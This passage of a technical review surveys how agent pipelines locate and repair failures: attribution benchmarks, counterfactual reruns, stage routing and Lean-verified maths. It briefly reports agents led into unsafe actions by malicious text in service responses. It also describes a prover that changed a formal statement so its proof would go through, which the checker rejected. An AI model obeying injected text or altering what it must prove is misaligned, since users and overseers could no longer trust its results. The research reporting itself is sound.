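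Without the filter, going from ten attempts to twenty gained less than one percentage point, just as more restarts don't help when the column is wrong. With the filter, accuracy rose from 36.4% with one attempt to 78.4% with twenty. Each attempt translated the puzzle afresh, so some of the translations were correct. Restarts can therefore help with a grounding error if they repeat the reading of the problem as well as the search, and if a check can separate good readings from bad ones. These results also come from an older generation of models. With GPT-5.2, the same method got about 94% right, and Kimi-K2.5 did as well with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (95.7%) as with the method (95.4%).

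*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) divides failures more finely. Models have to work out the laws of motion in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. A model places particles, observes how they move, and proposes a law, with up to sixteen rounds of experiments. In five runs on each of eleven worlds, Claude Opus 4.7 missed the threshold for prediction error in 30 of 55 runs and GPT-5.5 in 20. Opus 4.7 then summarised each failed run and assigned it to the one missing capability that seemed most to blame.

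| Missing capability | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Handling close approaches between particles in code | 2 | 8 |
| Designing experiments that tell rival hypotheses apart | 8 | 1 |
| Writing code that matches the stated reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Telling a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Acting on signals from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Knowing when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |

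It also assigned each run to a layer of reasoning. Opus 4.7 had 8 runs under execution (right idea, wrong code), 10 under reasoning (a wrong inference from the data), 8 under self-monitoring (ignoring a contradiction), 3 under prior knowledge (never considering the right class of law), and 1 under perception (missing the signal in the data). GPT-5.5 had 8 under execution, 5 under reasoning, 2 under self-monitoring, 5 under prior knowledge, and none under perception.

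The two lists don't agree well where they overlap. "Considering the right kind of law" accounts for 15 runs on the first list, while "never considering the right class of law" accounts for 8 on the second. Each run had to get a single label from each list, and one of the two models under study assigned the labels. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The counts are better treated as a rough picture than as measured rates.

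Even so, they show that the three causes do not cover many of the failures, since 16 of the 50 were in execution. In one world, four of five GPT-5.5 runs identified the right force, but their code failed when a particle passed straight through the centre. Another run never varied one of the particle properties on its own and concluded that the property had no effect. Widening the set of laws would not have helped that run, because it lacked the data to choose among them.

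Other failures fit the three causes well. In a world where the force periodically changes direction, Opus 4.7 succeeded in one run and failed in another that differed only in the random seed. In the successful run, the model noticed the oscillation in its first data and then measured over longer periods. In the failed run, it guessed a constant force from the early motion, then measured over ever shorter periods, which were too short to show the oscillation. It submitted its answer after five of sixteen rounds. The successful run shows that the model could reach the right answer, but in the failed run its first guess led it away.

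*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "grounding" in a different sense, counting as grounding errors any claims that an agent's own data do not support, such as misread or invented results. An agent that accurately reports the wrong column makes no grounding error in this sense. The paper's other categories are exploration errors (too narrow a range of hypotheses), cognitive errors (keeping a belief after recognising evidence against it) and implementation errors. In 243 runs by a simple agent on a test of altered physical laws, grounding errors occurred in 25.1%, exploration errors in 16.9% and cognitive errors in 15.7%. Exploration errors were the most common kind on a chemistry test, so the mix depends on the task.

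Several other systems sort failures by the response each should trigger. *A-SR* (2026), which also searches for formulas, separates invalid programs, unstable fitting of constants, and long runs of valid formulas that bring no improvement. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) classes failed research attempts as unsound methods or misaligned experimental designs, and repairs coding faults separately. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) used another model to examine 60 failed coding runs and grouped the failures into strategic misalignment, stagnation in local optima, and execution errors. Stagnation is a symptom that either a search-space or an initialisation error could produce.

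### Mixed cases

Search-space and initialisation errors are easy to separate in the sine example because we know what a cubic can express, but we can't list everything a language model might write. Suppose a prompt asks for a formula and shows three examples, all polynomials, when the right answer is a sine. The model can still write a sine, so strictly speaking the answer is reachable and the prompt is just a bad starting point. But if the model writes a sine only once in a thousand attempts, a loop limited to twenty attempts has about a 2% chance of producing one, so the prompt has nearly the same effect as excluding sines from the search space.

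Rewording the prompt both changes the starting point and widens the practical candidate set, so if the retry succeeds, it is unclear whether the original starting point or the original candidate set caused the failure. Kabra and colleagues added hints about a surface's coordinates, symmetries or scientific field. Correct hints brought the fitted surfaces closer to the true ones on average for all four systems tested, though sometimes only slightly. Wrong hints often made the results much worse.

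*Draft-and-Prune* has cleaner evidence, because its pipeline writes a plan in ordinary language before each program, and Ni and colleagues varied the temperature of the planning step alone. At temperature 0, at least one of GPT-4o's twenty attempts was right for 61.3% of questions. At temperature 1, this rose to 83.9%, although the share of individual attempts that were right stayed at 39%. The higher temperature helped because the attempts no longer all started from nearly the same plan. So for many questions the model could write a correct program, but not from its usual plan.

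A small budget causes a related problem, because a run of failures cannot distinguish "unreachable" from "not yet reached". If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $n$ failures in a row remain at least 5% likely for any $p$ up to

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

That is 45% for five attempts, 14% for twenty and 1% for three hundred. In the sine example, ten random starts all miss the deep valley 21% of the time. Someone who saw only those ten failures might wrongly blame the formula.

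A pattern shared by failed attempts can be more informative than the number of failures. One of the *DiscoverPhysics* worlds has three hidden kinds of particle that exert different forces. All ten runs, five from each model, failed. The failure count alone could owe a lot to chance, but all ten runs submitted a law in which every particle exerts the same kind of force. In one GPT-5.5 run, four consecutive fits levelled off at about the same error, and the model still didn't try another kind of law. This points to a kind of hypothesis that the models weren't considering, so a prompt that suggests hidden differences between particles would be a better test than ten more runs with the old prompt.

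In *Draft-and-Prune*, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew, so many failures with few attempts occurred because the model had not yet produced a correct one. After twenty attempts, GPT-4 still got 51 questions wrong. In 16 of these, a correct program survived the filter but lost the vote. In another 16, programs survived but none was correct, and in the remaining 19 the filter discarded every program. For these last two groups, 35 questions in all, twenty attempts are too few to show whether the model was unable to write a faithful program or would do so only rarely.

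## Finding the step that caused a failure

Knowing the kind of error doesn't tell a pipeline where to resume work. For that it needs the step at which the run went wrong. Researchers look for this step in the trace, the step-by-step record of a run, and call the search failure attribution. Their usual target is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, define its position as

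$$k = \min\{\,j : \text{some } s'_j \text{ makes } R(j, s'_j) \text{ succeed}\,\}.$$

Here $R(j, s'_j)$ is a new run that keeps every step before $j$, replaces step $j$ with $s'_j$, and regenerates all later steps.

Taken literally, the formula can count a step as decisive even if the replacement is no better than the original, because the later steps are also new and the rerun can succeed by luck. With enough reruns, the first step would nearly always qualify. In practice, a step should count as decisive only if correcting it makes success more likely than rerunning from the same point without the correction.

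Some failures have no single decisive step. If two separate mistakes each spoil the answer, correcting just one still leaves it wrong. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would recover the right answer, though its tests use cases with one labelled step.

### Four roles

*FALAT* sorts the steps around a suspected error into four roles. Suppose a team of agents must calculate the cost of hiring a hall for three evenings in 2026. The hall charges £240 an evening, up from £200 in 2025, so the right answer is £720.

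| Step | What happens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner asks for "the price list" without giving a year | Contributing factor |
| 2 | The searcher opens the 2025 list and reports £200 an evening | Root cause |
| 3 | The calculator multiplies 200 by 3 and gets £600 | Propagation |
| 4 | The record-keeper notes that the total is £120 below the hall's quote, and no later step uses the note | Symptom |
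| 5 | The planner answers £600 | Propagation |

The root cause introduces the error. Propagation carries the error into later steps, including those that are correct given their input, like the multiplication in step 3. A symptom reveals the error without affecting what follows. A contributing factor influences the run but isn't enough to make it fail.

Step 1 is harder to classify than the table suggests. The vague request would have done no harm if the searcher had opened the current list, so it is only a contributing factor. But adding the year would probably have prevented the failure, and step 1 comes before step 2, so step 1 better fits the definition of a decisive error. Changing a step can prevent a failure even if that step alone was not enough to cause it. *FALAT* considers only steps that introduce an error, so a judge must still decide whether a vague request counts as an error.

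Most visible mistakes are consequences of earlier ones. In the 100 failed traces of *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), annotators marked 391 errors. They classed a third as root causes, 40% as propagated from earlier errors, and 27% as making an existing problem worse. The first mistake in a trace isn't always the cause of the failure, because a later step may have corrected it.

### How well models find the step

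Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which agents with different roles exchange messages. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and a model must identify both from the trace. The best of the three methods they tried found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

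The table gives later results as percentages. The "automatic" runs come from agent teams assembled by a program, and the "hand-built" runs, which have longer traces, come from a system designed by people. The Who&When figures come from Rafi and colleagues' comparison.

| Runs | Model | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatic (126) | GPT-4.1 | 59.5 | 21.9 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
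| | *FALAT* with MiniMax 2.5 | 68.0 | 46.0 |
| Who&When, hand-built (58) | GPT-4.1 | 37.9 | 3.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 18.9 |
| | *FALAT* with DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.0 | 29.1 |
| Who&When Pro, one system (311) | GPT-4.1 | not scored | 58.8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | not scored | 57.2 |
| | o3 | not scored | 56.3 |

*FALAT* first describes how the task should have gone, based on the question, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between. It then maps the dependencies between steps, narrows the trace to at most three suspects, and has a model judge whether correcting each one would have produced the right answer. Removing the dependency labels lowered step accuracy by 4.7 points on the automatic runs and 3.4 on the hand-built ones. No published ablation removes the judgement about corrections, and *FALAT* never runs a corrected trace to check it.

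Part of the difficulty on Who&When comes from the benchmark. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-built runs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding the annotators' instructions to the prompt. They also reviewed 29 labelled runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Some runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, so asking for one decisive step made little sense.

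*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disputed labels by creating the failures. Its pipeline takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to some step, inserts an error there, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only runs whose outcome changes from success to failure. The pipeline produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 source benchmarks, each with a known faulty step.

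However, injected errors can leave traces of their own. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026), who also measured the Who&When Pro scores in the table, studied an agent that plays a text game in runs of 30 steps. A word-counting classifier that saw each step alone, without the task, found the error in all 311 runs. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error because of how the pipeline resumed the run. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the error labels from these runs scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the reasoning continued past the error. The untrained models in the table lost at most 9 points, so they had apparently not relied on where the reasoning stopped.

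*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides reflection into three questions: whether a run contains a failure, which steps it occurred in, and what it was. The benchmark has 1,821 annotated runs across six tasks, including text adventures, household chores and web shopping. It doesn't require identifying the responsible agent, and it scores the location by how much the predicted range of steps overlaps the annotated range.

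| Question | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the run contain a failure? (accuracy) | 94% | 95% |
| Where is it? (average overlap, from 0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| What was it, given the right steps? (model-judged score, from 0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Each model got all three right in sequence in fewer than 30% of runs. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided repeating the mistake 48.5% of the time after a fully correct reflection and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Avoidance was slightly lower when the reflection had the right location, whether or not the diagnosis was right, than when it didn't (34.6% against 39.6%). The researchers suggest that a right location with a wrong diagnosis may mislead the agent. But the figures pool six tasks with very different avoidance rates, which could account for some of the pattern.

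Somewhat newer models also usually miss the exact step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 21.9% of software engineering runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 26.8% and 45.8%. An answer that is a few steps off can be useful if the retry starts a few steps early, but it doesn't identify what to correct.

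### Why reading a trace isn't enough

An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded without it. A trace records only one run, so a reader has to guess whether that is true. A mistake that looks serious may occur just as often in successful runs.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that responses from online services carried 84.9% of the malicious text that led agents to take unsafe actions. This high share mostly reflected how the benchmark's makers had built it, since 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the text through this channel. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data showed no clear difference between channels.

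Giving the judge more than a transcript can help. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, GPT-5.2 Codex could run code and tests while it investigated failures on software tasks. It agreed with human annotators almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.83 versus 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The benefit varied by model, and weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. But running the tests only establishes what is wrong with the result. To find out whether a particular step caused the failure, someone has to change that step and continue the run.

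### Intervening and rerunning

*DoVer* does this automatically. It splits a failed run into trials wherever the agents made a new plan, and proposes a faulty step in each trial. It then rewrites the plan or instruction at that step, restores the saved state from just before the step, and lets the agents continue. It tests each edit with three reruns, and a diagnosis counts as validated if at least two succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents mostly carried out the edit but made little or no progress. Most of the other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit.

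| Failed tasks | Edited trials | Successful reruns | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Additional easy GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

AssistantBench and GAIA are sets of questions that require browsing and other tools. The few remaining trials made progress without succeeding often enough. In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent couldn't find a data file, so the edit told it to open the file, which it had already done. The agents followed the instruction and failed again, so the diagnosis was wrong, though someone reading the trace might well have accepted it.

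A successful rerun is weaker evidence than a refutation like this one. The edited instruction may help for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, and Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same run. The rerun might also have succeeded without any edit. Ma and colleagues compared *DoVer* with two methods that add a critique at the end of the run, neither of which rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA cases. That comparison favours intervening earlier, but it doesn't include a rerun from the same point with the original instruction. This control matters because resets without a hint rescued 16% of failing runs in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. That figure can't simply be subtracted from *DoVer*'s 17.6%, because the agents and tasks were different.

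### How many reruns a claim needs

Suppose a rerun without any edit succeeds with probability $q$. A useless edit then passes the two-out-of-three test with probability

$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3.$$

The chance that a useless edit passes is 7% for $q = 0.16$, 22% for $q = 0.3$ and 50% for $q = 0.5$. Testing several suspects makes a false validation more likely. With three useless edits and $q = 0.3$, the chance that at least one passes is 52%.

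The remedy is to run both versions repeatedly from the same state. Three successes out of three with the edit and none out of three without it could still be chance. If three of the six runs were going to succeed regardless of the edit, all three would land in the edited group one time in twenty. With four runs of each version and the same all-or-nothing split, the chance is one in seventy. Such small samples suffice only when the edit nearly always works and the original nearly always fails. If the original succeeds 20% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about a dozen runs of each version when the edit raises success to 80%, about 40 when it raises it to 50%, and about 300 when it raises it to 30%.

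All this assumes that the software restores the saved state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption on 24 saved states from a benchmark where tools sometimes fail at random. To rule out variation from a language model, they used a fixed program to choose the actions. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every divergence. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem.

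They argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should restore a state of the run, change only that part of the history, and continue. They also ask for either a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs, or repeated runs with a matching control. They would accept a method that reads traces if it had been validated against such experiments. The experimenter can correct the error in the history, replace it with neutral text of the same length, attribute the same text to a different source, or insert an error into a sound history. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, which they cite, moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from users, tools or memory, and the rate at which models openly corrected them rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

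If an agent has deleted a file, removing the deletion from its history doesn't bring the file back, so the rerun has to start before the deletion to measure the full effect of the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp credit *DoVer* and several other systems with running real interventions, but found none that reported how faithfully it restored the original state. They acknowledge that their own experiments don't meet the full standard either.

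### Ranking rival explanations

Running experiments like these after every failure often takes too many resources. SAGE, the research system in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, still diagnoses failures by reading, but it considers several explanations before acting on one. The system writes code, runs experiments and drafts a paper. If an experiment produces no measurements, SAGE repairs the code. Otherwise, it gathers the results, a summary of the code, and figures showing whether successive attempts are still improving.

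From this material, a model proposes three to five explanations, each with supporting evidence and a suggested fix. SAGE rejects the set if any explanation lacks concrete evidence or if they all blame the same level of the work (the method or the experimental design). In a separate call, the model, prompted to be sceptical, checks each explanation against its evidence and scores its severity from 0 to 1. A fixed rule then maps the highest-scoring explanation to an action, from accepting the result to abandoning the hypothesis. If another check finds that the experiment produced valid but weak results, SAGE can refine the method but cannot discard the hypothesis.

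In a forecasting project, SAGE first repaired a program that had no working entry point. The next run gave error scores of 23 and 49, where 1 means about as accurate as a naive forecast. SAGE attributed these implausible scores to a mistake in the denominator of the scoring formula and corrected it. Repairing only the entry point would have left wrong scores in the results.

The comparison system used the same research software as SAGE but wrote a single free-form reflection after each failure. SAGE obtained at least one relevant measurement on 11 of 12 topics, and the comparison system on 5. Excluding two topics where infrastructure faults stopped the comparison system, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the comparison system on 5 of 10. The two systems' results differed on four of those ten topics, all in SAGE's favour, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if each system were equally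 likely to do better on each of the four.

SAGE and the comparison system didn't always face the same failure. On one quantum computing topic, the comparison program crashed because its code contained stray prose, while SAGE's first recorded problem was a measurement that had stopped changing. SAGE also made more recovery attempts on several topics, whereas the comparison system never made more than two. The ablation removed both the rival explanations and the rule that acts on them, so it can't show whether considering several explanations was what helped. Testing that would require a version that generates one explanation but keeps the evidence check, the rule and the same number of retries.

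SAGE scored 52.0 out of 100 on code, results and write-up combined, and the comparison system scored 24.8. A stricter review of the papers alone gave both systems only 2 or 3 out of 10. The recovery procedure seems to have helped more with producing working experiments than with writing good research papers.

### When a new attempt is cheaper

If a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time, a success takes five attempts on average. Confirming a single cause could take 80 reruns by the estimate above, 40 with the edit and 40 without. Finding the decisive step is therefore a poor use of compute for a one-off task with a reliable verifier and attempts that take little compute. Some attribution methods even require a successful attempt, so the user already has a right answer before the diagnosis starts. *HPFA*, for example, samples runs until it has both a success and a failure, then compares them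 to find where they diverge.

A quick diagnosis without confirmation costs less, but it can still cost more than it saves. Suppose a full attempt costs £1 and succeeds 20% of the time, so a success costs £5 on average. A diagnosis costs 50p and names the right step 30% of the time. The retry then succeeds 60% of the time after a right diagnosis and 10% after a wrong one, or 25% overall. If each retry repeats the whole run, a success costs £6 on average, which is more than without diagnosis. If it repeats only the last 30% of the run, a success costs £3.20. The saving therefore depends on keeping the earlier work. One tested diagnoser named the first stage almost every time, which would remove the saving because almost every retry would repeat the whole run.

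The objection is also weaker when the same fault will affect many tasks. Zhu and colleagues train a model on the causes they confirm, so that it can diagnose new failures without a successful run for comparison. *AgenTracer* likewise trains a small model on labels from replayed and deliberately broken runs. The computation spent on reruns is then spread over every later use of the model.

Fresh attempts help least when they all share the cause of the failure. In one of *DoVer*'s inconclusive cases, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent could only scroll one page at a time. Other runs failed because the agent couldn't read PDF files. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling command and fixed the PDF handling, *DoVer* solved three previously inconclusive cases.

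## Redoing only the faulty stage

A pipeline with three or four stages often doesn't need to identify the exact step that failed, because it only has to choose which stage to rerun. Using a diagnosis to make that choice is called routing. In the theatre problem, the pipeline went back to the program stage for the missing declaration and to the table stage for the swapped prices. In general, the pipeline keeps the outputs from before the faulty stage, then reruns that stage and every stage after it.

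If the pipeline restarts too late, such as at stage three when the fault is in stage one, the retry starts from the same bad input and will probably fail again. Restarting too early, such as at stage one when the fault is in stage three, may well succeed, but it repeats two stages that were fine and may introduce new mistakes in them.

### Why the later stages must run again

*EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent that operates OpenFOAM, a program for simulating the flow of air and liquids. The agent plans a simulation, writes the configuration files, runs the simulation and extracts the measurements. If a measurement is missing but the simulation saved the underlying data, the agent repeats only the extraction. If the configuration is wrong, the agent rewrites it and discards every result that depended on it. Otherwise, the repaired configuration could pass the checks because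 of measurements left over from the old simulation.

An agent can redo a faulty stage only if its checks detect the failure. On one benchmark, EasyFoam ran 123 of 126 simulations to completion, but only 52 met all the numerical and physical criteria. On a harder set of 100, it completed 72, and 6 met all the criteria. Some of the criteria relied on reference results that the agent did not have, so it could not use those criteria to decide what to redo.

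Regenerating the later stages would matter less if they could correct an earlier mistake themselves. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* by inserting a wrong intermediate result and a wrong answer into the first of four stages on 120 maths problems. Normally, each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, and Qwen3-14B solved 68 problems without the fault and 25 with it. When the stage right after the fault could also see the original problem, the model solved 64 with the fault. When all three later stages could see the problem, the model solved 72 with the fault and 104 without it.

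A stage that runs again should therefore receive the original task as well as its predecessor's output. Removing the faulty output is still safer. Bu and colleagues replaced it with an uninformative line and kept the problem visible to all later stages. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama-3.1-8B, with no detectable change for the two Qwen models. All four were small models with their reasoning mode off or absent. For three of them, a single direct call was also more accurate than the original four-stage pipeline running without a fault, so a single call may be better on problems like these.

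### What a rejection leaves open

When a check rejects the final output, the fault could be in any stage. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science (2026)* gives an example from a project in which agents translated a logic textbook into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One agent left out a condition at the very end of a long definition, and the early checks missed the omission. Later, an agent trying to prove a theorem kept failing on the cases that involved this definition and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents that inherit a faulty definition tend to work around it, whereas the human experts on the project often rewrote the statement and had the later work redone.

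Checking each stage separately helps, but a failed check doesn't always mean that stage caused the error. *From Logs to Faults (2026)* deals with pipelines that search documents before answering a question. Some of its checks compare a stage's output with the original question, so they can fail because of an error in an earlier stage. The system therefore combines the check results from all stages to identify the faulty one.

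Repeated rejections do provide some information. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the fault lies in an earlier stage, and that a local retry fixes a local fault half the time. After $n$ failed local retries, the chance that the fault lies earlier is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.5^n}.$$

If an earlier stage is at fault 20% of the time, and a local retry fixes a local fault half the time, the chance that the fault lies in an earlier stage rises to 33% after one failed retry, 50% after two and 80% after four. The chance that the next local retry will work falls from 40% to 10% over those four failures. If going back uses ten times as much compute as a local retry, the fifth retry saves on average only as much compute as it uses. A simple rule would be to retry locally four times and then go back. A model that diagnoses failures should do better than this rule to justify the compute it uses.

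### Two ways back in Magenta

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, Magenta, that takes a competition problem in ordinary language and tries to produce an answer with a proof that Lean accepts. The pipeline uses a diagnosis to decide whether to correct the mathematics or the code.

| Component | Task | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | Solves the problem in ordinary mathematical language and gives an answer | |
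| Formaliser | Writes a Lean statement saying that this answer is correct | If Lean can't process the statement, the formaliser draws a new one |
| Statement judge | Compares the statement with the problem and the proposed answer | If they don't match, the formaliser draws a new statement |
| Prover | Writes a Lean proof based on the reasoner's solution | |
| Lean checker | Accepts only a complete proof of the unchanged statement | The failed proof goes to the error judge |
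| Error judge | Labels the failure as "syntax" or "maths" | "Syntax" sends it to the prover, "maths" to the reasoner |

If the error judge labels a failure "syntax", the prover receives Lean's error message and repairs the proof, while the solution, answer and statement stay the same. If it labels the failure "maths", the reasoner receives the failed attempt with the error message and writes a new solution, and the formaliser and prover start again from there. The judge is prompted to choose "syntax" when the evidence is unclear and when a proof is merely difficult, so Magenta tries repairing the proof first in doubtful cases.

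Neither label makes Magenta rerun only the formaliser. If the statement judge accepts a misstatement, Magenta can replace it only by also generating a new solution with the reasoner, even if the old one was sound.

One problem from AIME 2026, an American school competition, is an example of a failure that is sent back to the reasoner. The task is to count the functions π from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} onto itself that return every number to its starting point after six applications, written $\pi^6 = 1$. The reasoner miscounted the nested brackets and used $\pi^7 = 1$ instead. Only the function that leaves every number in place satisfies $\pi^7 = 1$, so the reasoner answered 1.

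The formaliser works from the problem and the answer, without the reasoner's solution. It correctly wrote $\pi^6$ and stated that there is one such function. The statement is false, but the judge was right to accept it, since its task is to compare the statement with the problem and the proposed answer, not to solve the problem. The prover, which had to follow the reasoner's solution, changed the statement to $\pi^7$ and tried to prove that. Magenta's checker doesn't allow changes to the statement, and the error judge labelled the failure "maths".

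On its second attempt, the reasoner used $\pi^6$, counted the functions by their cycle lengths, and got 396. The formaliser wrote a new statement with this answer, and the prover found a proof that Lean accepted. If the judge had labelled the earlier failure a syntax error, the prover would have kept retrying a statement that has no proof until the judge gave a later failure a different label or the budget ran out.

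The error judge gave 14 failures the maths label while the smallest reasoner, K2-Horizon-7B, worked through the 30 AIME 2026 problems. Four came from misreading or miscopying the problem, such as using 1,000 in place of 10,000, four from unsupported steps, three from faulty calculations and one from an invalid construction. The judge sent the last two back to the reasoner after repeated repairs to the proof had failed, and the simple rule above would have done much the same.

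### What Magenta's ablations establish

With each of four reasoners, Magenta solved all 93 problems from the AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 competitions. K2-Horizon-7B alone solved 69, but it had one attempt per problem, while Magenta allowed up to 32 solutions, 512 formal statements per answer and 4,096 proofs per statement. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much routing contributes.

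Leang and colleagues also removed parts of the system. In the first test, Magenta accepted the first statement that Lean could process, without asking the statement judge. The percentages they report for AIME 2026 correspond to these counts out of 30:

| Version | Proof accepted | Proof accepted and answer correct | Accepted proofs with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With statement judge | 19 (63.3%) | 19 (63.3%) | 0 of 19 |
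| Without statement judge | 11 (36.7%) | 6 (20.0%) | 5 of 11 (45.5%) |

Removing the check probably reduced the number of accepted proofs because many misstatements are false or very hard to prove, and the prover gets stuck on them. In a separate audit, the judge rejected 67% of the statements that Lean could process, so the first such statement is usually a poor choice. Of the five wrong certificates, three proved an easier claim or one with the answer built in, one left out an essential part of the problem, and one misrepresented the geometry. The fall from 19 correct answers to 6 is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the fall from 19 accepted proofs to 11 is less certain with only 30 problems.

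The 63.3% is also well below the 100% that Magenta reached on the same competition. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It reports that the ablations ran in batches of 32 to save computation, but not whether this lowered the limits on attempts. A lower limit on formal statements could account for the gap, because the formaliser in this test covered only about 68% of the problems within six statements each and needed about 120 to cover them all. Whatever the cause, the two rows of the table can be compared fairly with each other, but not with the headline result.

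The second test replaced feedback and routing with independent proof attempts. On AIME 2026, K2-Horizon-7B solved 29 of 30 problems this way, compared with all 30 under the full system. On the problem it missed, the reasoner's first answer was wrong, so the formal statement was false and no proof attempt could succeed. Sampling a new solution might have fixed the error without any diagnosis.

The 29 successes are puzzling because K2-Horizon-7B answered only 24 of these problems correctly in its single-attempt test, which would suggest about six wrong first answers rather than one. The resampling run may have started from unusually good answers, or it may have resampled more than the proofs.

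On the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), independent attempts solved one of the six problems and the full system solved all six, but their budgets appear to have been unequal. The independent version had 8 to 16 attempts per problem. The full system needed an average of 5.7 rounds of mathematical correction, plus further proof repairs, and a single call to its prover could involve hundreds of queries to Lean. Leang and colleagues conclude that, under their budget, independent attempts had effectively no chance of solving most of these problems. However, even if each attempt had a 31% chance of success, eight attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. Sixteen attempts would all fail about as often if each had a 17% chance.

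The IMO result suggests that feedback and routing together helped on hard problems, but it can't show how much each contributed. Leang and colleagues didn't test a version that kept the feedback but chose between the prover and the reasoner at random, or one that always tried a few proof repairs before returning to the reasoner. Either comparison would show what the error judge adds.

### Finding the faulty translation

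*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, comes closer to isolating the value of a diagnosis. It applies the round trip described earlier to legal rules, translating each rule from English into logic, back into English, and into logic again. When a solver finds that the two logical versions aren't equivalent, a language model compares the input and output of each translation in order, looking for the first one that changed the meaning.

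The model's explanation can refer only to the two texts on either side of the faulty translation. The faulty stage uses this explanation to repair its output, and the pipeline then regenerates all later outputs. The pipeline allows at most three repair rounds per rule.

The study compares this scoped repair with repairing a randomly chosen stage and with regenerating all three translations. All methods started from the same initial outputs. The table shows how many rules ended with equivalent logical versions and, in brackets, the number of model calls per repaired rule.

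| Rules | Translation and repair | Diagnosis | No repair | Random stage | Full regeneration | Scoped repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (150) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude | 67 | 100 (12.3) | 97 (19.9) | 128 (7.2) |
| Traffic (150) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92 | 118 (9.8) | 127 (10.5) | 124 (14.6) |
| Traffic (150) | GPT-5.2 | Claude | 92 | | | 136 (7.9) |
| Wildlife (77) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude | 48 | 60 (11.7) | 63 (12.2) | 66 (9.5) |
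| Wildlife (76) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 51 | 59 (12.8) | 65 (11.6) | 60 (26.4) |
| Wildlife (76) | GPT-5.2 | Claude | 51 | | | 72 (6.1) |

On the traffic rules, scoped repair with Claude got 31 more rules through the check than full regeneration and used far fewer calls per repaired rule. It also led in two repeat runs, averaging 128.5 rules to full regeneration's 100.5. On the wildlife rules, scoped repair had a smaller lead, which disappeared in the repeats, where both methods averaged 66.5. The repeats didn't include the version in which Claude diagnosed GPT's work.

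Comparing scoped repair with repairing a random stage comes close to testing routing alone. However, only scoped repair tells the chosen stage what went wrong, so some of the gain may come from that explanation. The comparison would be cleaner if both methods gave their chosen stage an explanation of the mismatch between its input and output.

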